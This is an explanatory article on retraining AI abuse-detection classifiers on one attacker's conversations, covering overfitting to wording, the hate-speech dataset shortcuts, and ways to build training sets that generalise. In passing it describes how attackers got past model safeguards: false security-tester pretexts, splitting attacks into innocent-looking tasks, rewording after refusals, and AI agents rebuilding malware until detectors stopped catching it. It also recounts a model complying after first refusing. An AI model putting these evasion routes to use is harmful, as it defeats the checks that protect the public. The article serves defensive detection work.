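# Retraining abuse-detection classifiers on one attacker's conversations: how detectors overfit to wording, and how to test that they generalise

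## How an incident becomes a change to a detection model

Companies that offer AI models to the public look for people who misuse them, whether for fraud, hacking, covert propaganda or weapons work. They do much of this with abuse-detection classifiers, which are models that score how likely a message, conversation or account is to be misuse. They also use rules, which are hand-written or generated conditions, such as a text pattern, that flag whatever matches them. When a company discovers misuse, it normally bans the accounts and then tries to make its classifiers and rules better at finding that kind of abuse. The conversations from the case are the obvious material for the update, since they are real abuse and the company already holds them. But they all come from one source, so a classifier trained on them can learn how one person writes instead of what that person was trying to do.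 It may then miss the next attacker, or the same one using new wording.

An incident is one discovered case of misuse, together with the conversations the company recovers from it. Investigators call the person or group behind it the actor, and one actor may hold many accounts.

### What goes into a detector and what comes out

The smallest unit a classifier or rule can examine is a single message, which is enough when a request is harmful on its face. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests were refused nine times out of ten by Claude, Anthropic's model. The safeguards worked less well once the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking web-development jobs across later sessions. Refusal by the model is a different safeguard from a classifier, but a classifier that scores one message at a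 time has the same weakness.

A whole conversation gives a detector more evidence, but sometimes still not enough. In another of the 2026 cases, a China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic, nothing in any single exchange revealed the deception or the charges to users. In a case like that, it is more useful to examine the account's full history, payment details and network addresses, or a group of accounts, since one operator may use several. One operator of a fake-news business in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and OpenAI (2025) traced a set of malware-writing accounts to a single Russian-language operator.

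A detector may not need the wording at all if it works at the account level. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that created four accounts in October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that other firms had already reported. Automated checks banned two of the accounts at once, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. But even with account-level data, one company sees only part of an attacker's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and some actors use several AI models at different points in their work.

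A rule gives a yes or a no, while a classifier gives a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company decides what score is high enough to act on. Once a conversation is flagged, the system can block the reply, a person can review the exchange, and the company can ban the account. All three happened in a case from May 2026. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Staff reviewed the request, noticed that a military institute would do the work, and opened an investigation even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. They found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts but reports that the operator regained access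 within days.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a platform handles a million conversations a day, of which 200 are abusive. Recall is the share of abusive conversations that the detector flags, so if it flags 160 of the 200, recall is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, so if it flags 1,000 of the 999,800 harmless ones, the rate is about 0.1%. Even with high recall and a low false-positive rate, roughly six of every seven flags are false alarms (1,000 out of 1,160), because harmless conversations outnumber abusive ones by about five thousand to one.

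The threshold is the score above which the company flags a conversation. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 might raise recall from 80% to 90%, catching 20 more abusive conversations a day. It might also raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, flagging about 4,000 more harmless conversations a day for someone to review. A claim that a retrained classifier finds more abuse is therefore hard to assess without the classifier's false-positive rate at the same threshold.

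Overfitting happens when a classifier learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new cases. If a retrained classifier flags 98% of the first actor's conversations but only 40% of a second actor's, and both actors wanted the same thing, overfitting is the first explanation to check. Drift is change over time in what abusive or harmless conversations look like. A classifier with 80% recall in January may have 60% in June, although nobody has changed it, because actors have switched to other wording or tools. One espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

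Recall is harder to measure than most other metrics. A company can count the conversations it flagged, and reviewers can judge how many were harmless, but nobody can count the abuse that went unnoticed. In practice, engineers measure recall on a set of conversations that people have already labelled, so the result depends on whose conversations are in the set. If they all come from the latest incident, the figure only shows how well the detector catches that one actor.

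### From discovery to update

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The first four run from discovery to the ban.

Anthropic detects abuse through automated tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Clio, its privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations in bulk, turned up a Russian-speaking malware developer. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian Wagner Group, led to an account producing radio propaganda in the Central African Republic. How a case was found matters for the update because the classifier can already recognise, at least in part, the abuse it flagged itself, whereas it is more likely to have missed a case that came from elsewhere.

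Investigators then review what the actor did, look for related accounts and, where the evidence allows, work out who is responsible. Attribution determines which accounts belong together, and so which conversations count as one actor's, but not which of those conversations are abusive. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

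A ban stops only the banned accounts, and a determined actor opens others, as the chikungunya case showed. Anthropic says it expected the Bangladeshi fake-news operator to return, so it went beyond a ban and built detections around the "behavioral signatures" of his operation.

Anthropic describes the fifth step, strengthening, in one sentence, saying that the team turns its findings into improvements to classifiers, policies and product safeguards. For a classifier, this involves at least four tasks. Someone extracts the patterns that mark the activity. Engineers then retrain the classifier on labelled examples, or write a rule instead. They test the result on conversations kept out of training, and they release it with a chosen threshold.

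A distinctive pattern may be easy for an attacker to change, or may also appear in unrelated content. The Bangladeshi operator's software asked for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image prompts, a very distinctive pattern that he could change quickly. An actor in Kenya asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous political comment. He used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands, so a detector keyed to it would flag those promotions along with the political tweets. Anthropic built detections on the signatures of both operations but does not publish the features they use.

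### What companies say they changed

The fullest public statements about changes after named incidents come from Anthropic. The table gives seven of them.

| Incident and date of Anthropic's report | How it came to light | What Anthropic says it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion against at least 17 organisations, August 2025 | Threat hunting by investigators | Tailored classifier; another new detection method |
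| North Koreans in fraudulent remote jobs, August 2025 | Public reporting and private intelligence sharing | Tools for collecting, storing and matching known indicators |
| Sale of ransomware, August 2025 | Anthropic does not say | New methods for detecting malware upload, modification and generation |
| State-sponsored espionage, November 2025 | Detection after sustained activity | Better cyber classifiers; prototypes for early detection of autonomous attacks |
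| Fake news in Bangladesh, September 2026 | Internal investigation | Detections based on behavioural signatures |
| Fake grassroots politics in Kenya, September 2026 | Tip from OpenAI | Detections based on behavioural signatures |
| Chinese police and state-security surveillance of dissidents, September 2026 | Anthropic does not say | Findings fed into new safeguards and into model training |

Only some of these are updates to a classifier. Matching on indicators such as known internet addresses works whatever the actor writes, but fails when the actor changes addresses. In the entry on surveillance, Anthropic also admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". In one case Claude refused a request and then complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

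The data-extortion case is the clearest example of an update aimed at one actor. The actor used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into networks, steal records and draft ransom demands, some of them above $500,000. He kept his instructions in a file that the agent loaded as context for every interaction. The file included a cover story for the model, claiming that he was testing network security under official support contracts. According to the full report, Anthropic "began developing" a classifier for this type of activity in response. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the summary Anthropic published the same month, says the company has developed one. The difference may just be loose drafting, but it leaves open whether the classifier was in use by the end of August. Training on these conversations also risks overfitting. If the same file was loaded in every session,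 its phrases would appear in all the positive examples, and a classifier could do very well on them by recognising the file.

The espionage case followed within weeks. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judges to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, a handful of them successfully. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate one at a time. Its operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. This got them past the safeguards long enough to launch the campaign, until the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) lists improvements to the company's "cyber-focused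 classifiers" and work on prototype systems for detecting autonomous attacks early. A shorter post with the same title says that Anthropic "developed better classifiers to flag malicious activity" but doesn't explain how they are better.

By September 2026 Anthropic was also reporting changes that covered a whole field of misuse. After investigating several weapons programmes, including a Yemeni cell that had test-fired a guided rocket, it launched a set of classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. A classifier like this can be trained on several actors' conversations, so it could learn what they have in common. Anthropic does not say what it trained these classifiers on.

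OpenAI's public reports emphasise responses other than changing detection models. Between February 2024, when it began publishing these reports, and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes its response as banning accounts and, where appropriate, sharing what it has learned. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts in detail, including their prompts, their fake personas and the links between their social media accounts, but mentions no change to a classifier. That is weak evidence about what OpenAI does internally, because the report's stated purpose is to help others identify and disrupt such operations.

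Anthropic does not give a recall or false-positive rate, before or after, for any of the updates in the table. It does not say how many conversations or actors the training data came from, or whether the data included harmless security work. None of the published accounts of these cases includes a test of the updated detector on an actor other than the one who prompted the update. Anthropic may well run such tests. It has a reason to keep the results private, since attackers could use a published recall figure to estimate their odds of being detected, and details of the features to work out what to change.

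The two 2025 cases happen to come close to such a test. The extortionist claimed to be an authorised security tester, and a few weeks after Anthropic reported on him, a different actor was using almost the same pretext with different tools, structure and aims. A classifier that had learned to recognise the abuse in the first case should have had some success with the second. But Anthropic does not say whether the tailored classifier was running by mid-September, or which of its detectors flagged the second actor, so it is unclear whether an update built on one actor helped to find the next.

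## Why a model trained on one attacker learns that attacker's wording

Engineers train a classifier on conversations labelled abusive or harmless, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The labels don't explain why a conversation is abusive. So when all the abusive examples come from one incident, any feature that identifies the attacker can predict the label as well as the abuse does, or better. Examples include a stock phrase, a language, a habit of numbering every instruction, the hours the attacker works or the name of a tool they built. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the abuse.

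### An invented incident

The incident and numbers in this example are invented. Actor A uses 12 accounts to steal data from company networks. When the AI company bans him, it has 600 of his conversations, all abusive. He usually starts by pasting in a pretext, a cover story that presents him as an authorised security tester, and 540 of the conversations contain the same phrase from it. The phrase also appears in 50 of the 100,000 harmless conversations the company uses for comparison, because a few real security consultants write that way.

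The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a feature is in abusive conversations than in harmless ones. For the phrase it is 0.90 divided by 0.0005, or 1,800. Simple classifiers add up the natural logarithms of these ratios, and the phrase contributes about 7.5 to the total.

A request to copy records out of someone else's network, unlike the phrase, reflects what the actor wants. Suppose it appears in 420 of his conversations, since the others are small technical jobs that look innocent, and in 1,000 of the harmless ones, since authorised testers ask for the same thing. Its likelihood ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.01, or 70, with a logarithm of about 4.2. By this measure the phrase is about 25 times stronger as evidence of abuse than the request. A human reader would know that the phrase is incidental, but this can't be inferred from the likelihood ratios.

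Actor B also steals data and asks for it in the same share of his conversations as A, but he has written his own cover story and uses A's phrase in only 6% of them. A classifier that uses both features starts from the odds of abuse in the training set, 600 to 100,000 or 0.006, and multiplies them by the ratio for each feature, assuming for simplicity that the features are independent. If B asks for the records without using the phrase, the request raises the odds to 0.42. But the missing phrase lowers them about tenfold to 0.042, a probability of 4%, because only 10% of A's conversations lack it, compared with 99.95% of the harmless ones. Without the phrase as a feature, the probability would have been 30%.

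If the company flags anything above 25%, the classifier with both features flags every conversation that contains the phrase and no others, so the request has no effect on the outcome.

| | Phrase and request | Request only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on Actor A | 90% | 70% |
| Recall on Actor B | 6% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 1% |

If the company looks only at Actor A, the classifier that relies on the phrase has higher recall and one-twentieth as many false alarms. An engineer comparing the two classifiers on the incident data would pick it, and that evidence would justify the choice.

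Most current classifiers are neural networks, which do not count features one at a time, but training pushes them in a similar direction. Under the usual training objective, each example pushes the classifier's output in proportion to the gap between its score and its label, so an abusive conversation that scores 0.99 pushes a hundredth as hard as one that scores 0. The network will probably learn the phrase early, because it is short and nearly always the same, and 540 of the 600 conversations will then soon have little effect on training. The other 60 still push the network towards something else, which could be the theft or equally another of A's habits.

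The 600 conversations are also weaker evidence than 600 independent ones, which would make the 90% figure accurate to within about two and a half percentage points. They all reflect one person's choice of cover story, so the company has only one observation for estimating how many future attackers will use the phrase. The 12 accounts don't add any, since the same person wrote from all of them. Keeping some conversations out of training, the usual precaution, doesn't help either. If engineers set aside 120 of the 600 at random, about 108 of those will contain the phrase, and measured recall will again be 90%.

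### The precedent in hate-speech detection

Hate speech researchers found this problem in real data in 2019. Many were training and testing on one collection of about 16,000 tweets, each labelled sexist, racist or neither. The best published methods scored above 93% on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are abusive. A perfect detector scores 100%.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, retrieved the tweets again and looked at who had written them. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, and the other wrote 96% of the racist ones. They calculated that a classifier that recognised only these two users, and labelled everyone else harmless, would score 87%.

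They then reran two of the leading methods. Both had errors that let test tweets influence training, and correcting these lowered the average F1 across the categories from 93% to 73% for one method and from 94.5% to 79.6% for the other. When they also split the data so that no user appeared in both training and test, the scores fell to 44% and 35%, and the two classifiers found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. The F1 scores before and after the split are not strictly comparable, because the later test merged sexist and racist tweets into one category, but a detector that misses this many hateful tweets from new users is still not much use.

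The split resembles an incident because, in effect, the experiment trained on two heavy offenders and tested on everybody else. Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class in the training set, and each of the two prolific users had written more than 15% of the hateful tweets, so both must always have been in the training set.

Arango and colleagues also tried a remedy, limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from another collection. The resulting training set was half the size and had a better spread of authors. On a separate test set of 9,000 tweets, F1 on the hateful class rose from 21% to 53% for one method and from 22% to 62% for the other, which they attribute to the better spread of users. But the false-positive rate on that set also rose, from 4% to 58% for one method and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the other, and overall accuracy fell for both. Part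 of the improvement came from the classifiers flagging far more tweets, hateful or not, perhaps because hateful tweets made up 42% of the new training set instead of 32%. Average F1 across the two classes rose by four and seven points, so the remedy probably helped, though much less than the F1 scores on the hateful class suggest.

A different shortcut in the same collection caused false alarms instead. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, also found that one person wrote 99% of the racist tweets in their copy. The sexist tweets were often about women commenting on football, because the collection's creators had searched for terms likely to appear alongside abuse. Words such as "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the strongest predictors of abuse. So the team trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that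 mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

Subject matter could mislead an AI company's classifier in the same way. If Actor A's conversations are nearly all about network security and the harmless examples are mostly about cooking and homework, the classifier can do well by recognising network security. It would then flag the work of real security testers and miss a data thief who never mentioned the subject.

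Deleting the offending words can leave other biases in place. Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and F1 on the same collection dropped from 80.5% to 74.7%. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how well the classifier detects abuse, but they warn that other biased words remained, since they had examined only the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse. Removing A's phrase would likewise leave his formatting and his language in the data.

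They also tested classifiers on collections other than the ones used to train them. The classifier trained on the football-heavy collection scored between 53% and 62% on other collections. Between two collections whose creators had sampled tweets and comments almost at random, scores stayed around 85% in both directions. Results were worst for collections with more implicit abuse, meaning abuse without any abusive word in it. Misuse of an AI system is often implicit too. The instructions in the dating-app case read like those of an ordinary product, so a classifier has few genuine cues in the text and is more likely to rely on accidental ones.

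Later work found similar errors outside the laboratory. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), researchers ran their best model on live Facebook posts and asked people with local knowledge to label a sample. The model flagged harmless posts that contained words common in its hateful training examples, and it missed hateful posts that lacked those words. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, compared the definition of hate speech behind each of six popular datasets with what models trained on them detect, and found gaps. Misuse detection may have the same problem, because a company's policy defines an abuse by what the user is trying to do, and the trained model may detect something else. *HateDay* (2024) described performance in real social-media settings as largely unknown. Its researchers labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random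 from a single day, which avoids the bias that comes from searching for particular words.

These findings concern short social-media posts, and the 2019 models learned much of their knowledge of language from the labelled tweets. A classifier built on a large language model starts with far broader knowledge and may rely less on one author's vocabulary, but the 2019 figures cannot show how much less. The concentration of abusive examples among a few authors, however, came from the data rather than the models. A company's data from a single incident is even more concentrated, because one attacker wrote every abusive example.

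### Attackers can change their wording cheaply

Nobody in the example has tried to evade detection so far; Actor B escaped the phrase detector simply by being a different person. Actors who do try to evade detection create a further problem, because the features a classifier learns most easily also tend to be the easiest to change.

A well-known ranking of such features among security practitioners is David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which orders the traces attackers leave by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can detect them. Hash values are at the bottom. They are short codes computed from a file, and they change completely if a single bit of the file changes. Next come internet addresses, which an attacker can swap with almost no effort, and domain names, which take a little money and perhaps a day or two to replace. Above these are artefacts, the distinctive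 marks an attacker's activity leaves on a network or computer, such as an odd label that a program attaches to its web requests. If defenders can detect those, the attacker has to reconfigure his software. If they can detect his tools, however he disguises them, he has to find or write new ones. Tactics, techniques and procedures, the way he goes about the work, are at the top, and if defenders can detect these he has to learn new behaviour or give up. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) works from the same premise and describes a methodology first released in 2023 by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense at MITRE, an American research organisation.

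Bianco wrote his post because of how defenders were using a newly published report on a Chinese hacking group. They were loading its long list of domain names into their systems and paying little attention to an appendix on the behaviour of more than 40 of the group's tools. The domain names were easier to use, but they were also among the easiest things for the group to replace. Retraining a classifier on raw conversations can also make it rely on features the attacker can easily replace, even if nobody intends this, because training favours whatever separates the two sets of examples most easily.

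The pyramid was about files and networks, so applying it to conversations is an analogy, though a fairly natural one. An exact phrase is like a hash value, because a small edit defeats the match. A classifier that also catches near-copies of the phrase resembles a fuzzy hash, a code that stays similar when a file changes slightly. Bianco placed fuzzy hashes near the top, with tools, but a new cover story defeats both the exact match and the classifier. A prompt template corresponds to an artefact, and the software that sends the prompts corresponds to a tool. Splitting an intrusion into innocent-looking tasks is a technique. The pyramid does not include the actor's aim, which is the only thing a data thief has to keep the same.

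Bianco's ranking was a practitioner's judgement, and AI has since made some of the middle levels easier to change. The best example is GTG-20006, Anthropic's name for an espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware. Public reporting and Anthropic's own attribution both link it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The agents monitored whether security products were detecting the malware. When one did, they found the parts that had given it away, changed them, and repeated this until nothing detected it. The new version then went to servers ready for live operations. Bianco expected attackers to need real time to get around this kind of detection. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it says attackers can outrun defenders this way "at least in theory".

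This case concerns malware, so it is evidence about wording only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in one important respect. An attacker can test a file against security products until it passes, but gets no such feedback from an abuse-detection classifier that silently sends conversations to a reviewer. Even after a ban, the attacker would have to guess which feature was responsible. Against a phrase detector, however, almost any rewording that drops the phrase would work.

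Anthropic's cases provide more direct evidence of rewording, although it came in response to refusals or blocks, not to a retrained classifier. Claude refused some requests from a company selling election manipulation in Malaysia, including one after it identified a document as political defamation. The company negotiated cleaner wording and kept building the same capability. The operator behind the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic had Claude score his staff's articles partly on political loyalty. After Claude flagged the political weighting, he relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The chikungunya research that Anthropic blocked in May 2026 later reappeared in materials that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. Anthropic takes these materials as a sign that the research had moved beyond a funding proposal.

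### When an attacker's wording is worth learning

A classifier that learns one attacker's wording can still catch a good deal of future abuse, because real attackers often reuse their scripts. In Anthropic's 2026 report, actors in several influence operations kept their doctrine in files that they reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites with prompts that always specified the same output structure, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.

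The objection is stronger when different people share a script. One influence operation aligned with an Iranian opposition group ran on a shared AI agent whose memory files held lists of banned words and approved sources. The operation's members had no account infrastructure in common, yet Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. A Chinese state security bureau wrote up its workflow as a manual, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst. Another actor was preparing a course to teach his methods. A classifier that had learned the wording of such a script from one user might well recognise the next user who followed it.

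Suppose that, after the invented incident, a share *s* of abusive conversations comes from Actor A or people using his script, and the rest resemble Actor B's. The classifier that relies on the phrase then has an expected recall of 0.90*s* + 0.06(1 − *s*), which is 73% if the script accounts for 80% of the abuse and 14% if it accounts for 10%. The classifier that looks only at the request has 70% recall whatever the value of *s*, so relying on the phrase gives higher recall only when the script accounts for more than about three-quarters of the abuse. The phrase-based classifier also has a much lower false-positive rate, which is an advantage at any level of reuse.

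*s* is probably highest just after a ban, when the same actor opens new accounts with the files he already has. Anthropic reasonably expected the Bangladeshi fake-news operator to return this way, because he had already used the same software across many accounts. *s* falls when the actor rewrites his prompts or other people take up the same abuse independently. A company can't observe *s* directly, because its detector is most likely to miss the conversations that don't use the script. If it estimates reuse from the conversations it flags, it will conclude that nearly everyone uses the script.

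Reuse also helps only if harmless users don't share the script. The Kenyan operator used his tweet template for retail brands as well as politics. Several of the cyber operations Anthropic investigated ran on publicly available frameworks for offensive security agents, such as PentAGI, or on software derived from them. A detector trained on one such operation could recognise others by the framework's standard prompts, but it would also flag anyone using the framework to test their own systems.

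If an actor's wording is distinctive and the actor is likely to return, the company can flag the wording with a separate rule instead of training a classifier on it. The rule would catch Actor A's next account, and the classifier would no longer give Actor B a lower score for not using Actor A's phrase.

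## Building a training set from one attacker's conversations

A separate rule can detect Actor A's wording, so the classifier can learn what he was trying to do. Turning his 600 conversations into a training set for this takes seven steps. The order matters because the later steps rely on notes that annotators make in the first.

### Annotating by aim

Annotators read each conversation and record its aim, pretext, wording, sequence of steps and tool use in separate fields. One of Actor A's conversations might produce this record:

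| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Copy staff records from a network the user has no right to enter |
| Pretext | Authorised security tester |
| Wording | The stock phrase; numbered instructions |
| Sequence of steps | Map the network, find the database, copy it, estimate what the owner would pay |
| Tool use | A coding agent running a network scanner |

Only the aim decides whether a conversation counts as abusive. Engineers can use the other fields to look for shortcuts before training. If every conversation in which the user claims to be a security tester is abusive, the pretext alone predicts the label, so engineers have to find harmless conversations with the same pretext. Annotators also need a written definition of the aim. Without one, each will apply their own and widen the kind of gap that Khurana and colleagues found between a definition and the model trained on it.

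The hardest of the 600 conversations to label are the 180 in which A asked only for small technical jobs. The company knows from its investigation that these served the theft, but if it labels a request to compress a folder as abusive, the classifier can only connect the label with how A wrote the request. Engineers should leave these conversations out of the training data for a detector that scores one conversation at a time, but include them for a detector that scores whole accounts, because it can use the rest of the sequence.

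Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem inside single exchanges in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The Anthropic researchers trained a small classifier to score a reply while the model was still writing it, but their labels covered whole exchanges. If two replies begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score of the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless. They changed the training objective to give very little weight to the parts the classifier already scored as harmless.

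If annotators skipped this step, the conversations labelled abusive will be exactly those from banned accounts. A reviewer who read a sample without knowing who wrote it would probably call about 30% of A's conversations harmless.

### Removing personal data and identifiers

A data thief's conversations can contain stolen records, including the names, passwords and medical details of people who have never used the AI system. They also contain the thief's own identifiers, such as account numbers, server addresses and file paths. Engineers should remove the stolen records before training to protect the victims. They should also remove the identifiers, which appear only in the thief's conversations, because a classifier could use them to pick out those conversations almost perfectly without learning to recognise abuse.

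The usual method is to replace each item with a placeholder, such as "[name]". The harmless conversations need the same treatment, because otherwise the placeholder would appear only in abusive ones and the classifier would learn it as a shortcut. Investigators still need the originals to match known addresses and domains, so the company can keep them in a restricted store. It should also keep a code for each actor in a field outside the text, because several later steps depend on knowing who wrote what.

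For harmless examples, a company can avoid much of the privacy problem by not using customers' conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier Anthropic study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected their pool of harmless examples from outside contractors instead. But contractors may not write like customers, and Cunningham and colleagues list data closer to real traffic among the improvements they would still like to make.

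To check whether the classifier learned identifiers from the training set, an engineer can change a name or address in a conversation and score it again. The score shouldn't change.

### Weighting duplicates and adding other actors

Actors reuse their prompts, so many of the 600 conversations are near-copies. Engineers can find these by searching for long runs of shared words, or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose they find 40 distinct scripts in A's conversations, one of which he pasted 300 times. If engineers do nothing, that script supplies half of the abusive examples. If they give every script the same total weight, each of the 300 copies counts for 1/300 of a script, and together they make up 2.5% of the weight of the abusive examples. Weighting the copies is better than deleting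 them, because small differences between them show what A changes from one use to the next.

If 30 of the 40 scripts contain A's phrase, grouping lowers the phrase's share of the abusive weight only from 90% to 75%. The share stays high because A wrote all 40 scripts.

The fourth step, adding other actors who had the same aim, makes more difference. The company can easily find them in past incidents using the aim field from the first step, though annotators may have to relabel old cases if the company's policy has changed. Each actor should carry the same total weight, however many conversations they had. Suppose the company finds four who wrote their own cover stories and used A's phrase in 6% of their conversations. Conversations containing the phrase then drop to about 20% of the abusive weight. If there are no past cases, the company can pay testers to attempt the same abuse on a closed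 system.

A broader set of abusive examples needs a broader set of harmless ones, or false alarms may rise, as they did when Arango and colleagues broadened their abusive set. If a count of training weight by actor and by script shows that one actor or script accounts for most of the total, someone skipped these two steps.

### Imitating an attacker or starting from written categories

Five actors still cover only a few of the ways a person might ask for help with data theft. A language model can write many more examples, and researchers have published two main ways to get it to do this.

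In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) generated training data from observed jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They showed a language model one successful jailbreak, asked it to summarise the strategy, and then asked for a new jailbreak in the same style with a different harmful goal. They did this 1,000 times for each strategy and trained several kinds of detector on the results and harmless queries. The best detector improved greatly as the number of generated jailbreaks grew.

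Their method keeps the style constant and varies the aim, which suits jailbreak detection because the same trick works for many requests. For Actor A, copying his style onto new aims would tie the abusive label even more tightly to his phrase. Variants of his conversations have to keep the aim and change the wording, the pretext and the order of the steps.

Sharma and colleagues started from written rules instead of an attack. Their "constitution" is a list of forbidden and allowed categories in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. It allows explaining household products or school chemistry. They then built the training set in four stages:

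1. A model trained to be helpful without refusing wrote requests covering every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model filtered out refusals that had slipped in.
3. Automatic transformations translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the instructions around them and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
4. The contractors' harmless examples went in alongside the generated ones.

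A model guarded by these classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts in a test using jailbreak techniques absent from the training transformations, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on a sample of Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic ran the jailbreak test itself, and it covers ten questions about chemical weapons, so it is weak evidence about misuse that looks like ordinary business. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues kept the same method of building training data and mainly changed other parts of the system, for example by having the classifier read each reply together with the request. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

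Imitation can only produce variations on attacks that somebody has already caught, while generation from categories may miss kinds of abuse that the policy's writers didn't think of. An incident can reveal a missing category. After Actor A, the company could add one for copying records out of a network under a claimed testing contract, and have a model write examples for it without seeing any of A's text. This is probably the safest way to use a single incident, because the new examples contain A's aim but none of A's habits. However, they may also lack details of real attacks that a policy writer wouldn't think to include. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the categories regularly as testing reveals weaknesses.

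### How varied model-written paraphrases are

Paraphrasing can keep a classifier from overfitting to particular patterns of language by widening the range of wording, according to *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025). This works only if the paraphrases really differ from each other, and recent evidence on whether they do is mixed.

LLM-generated text is weaker in the variety of its sentence structures than in its vocabulary. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that most of the models tested used more varied words than human journalists, but all of them used less varied sentence structures. It measured structural variety by entropy, which rises as a text spreads more evenly over more types of construction. Entropy was 3.34 for the journalists and between 3.22 and 3.28 for the models. Pooling the output of all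 the models gave 3.27, so using several models did not close the gap. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that texts rephrased by LLaMA, Meta's open model, were much more predictable than the originals and had more even sentence lengths. Newer models don't necessarily write more like people. Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six measures of vocabulary. All four models differed from the humans on every measure, and the two newest differed most, although one of them had a more varied vocabulary than the older models.

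Researchers disagree about how much language models repeat each other's ideas, as well as their wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an experiment in which 25 models each answered open-ended questions 50 times. If the models differed, the 50 most similar answers to a question would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Some passages were identical even when the question was reworded. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the original comparison was too easy, because it measured similarity against answers to unrelated questions. They argue that much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Some of the effect survives their stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers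 more diverse, so an engineer can give the generator a different pretext, level of skill and order of steps for each variant, instead of asking for 1,000 paraphrases with one instruction.

More diversity may not make a better classifier, though. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared six methods of adding training examples with language models against a method that adds copies of real examples from the rarer categories. Across seven public datasets of emotions, news topics and similar categories, the language-model methods did worse in 24 of 42 comparisons, about the same in 16 and better in two. The number of unique texts added had almost no relation to the classifier's performance. Longer texts and labels spread too evenly over the categories were both associated with worse results.

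This result is weak evidence for copying A's 300 repeated conversations instead of spreading their weight, because the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. The benchmark therefore favoured training data close to the original and did not test whether a classifier could recognise a new author. It also used small models, with about eight billion parameters, to write the examples. The result is still evidence against the common assumption that a thousand unique strings make a good training set. Grouping the variants the way engineers grouped A's conversations will show how many are really different. If 1,000 variants fall into 60 groups, they should have the total weight of 60 examples.

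*Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes training the paraphrasing model to produce more varied rewrites. Inoshita cites an average gain of about 10.5% for a paraphraser trained for diversity, on datasets with balanced categories. Abuse data isn't balanced, so the gain may not carry over.

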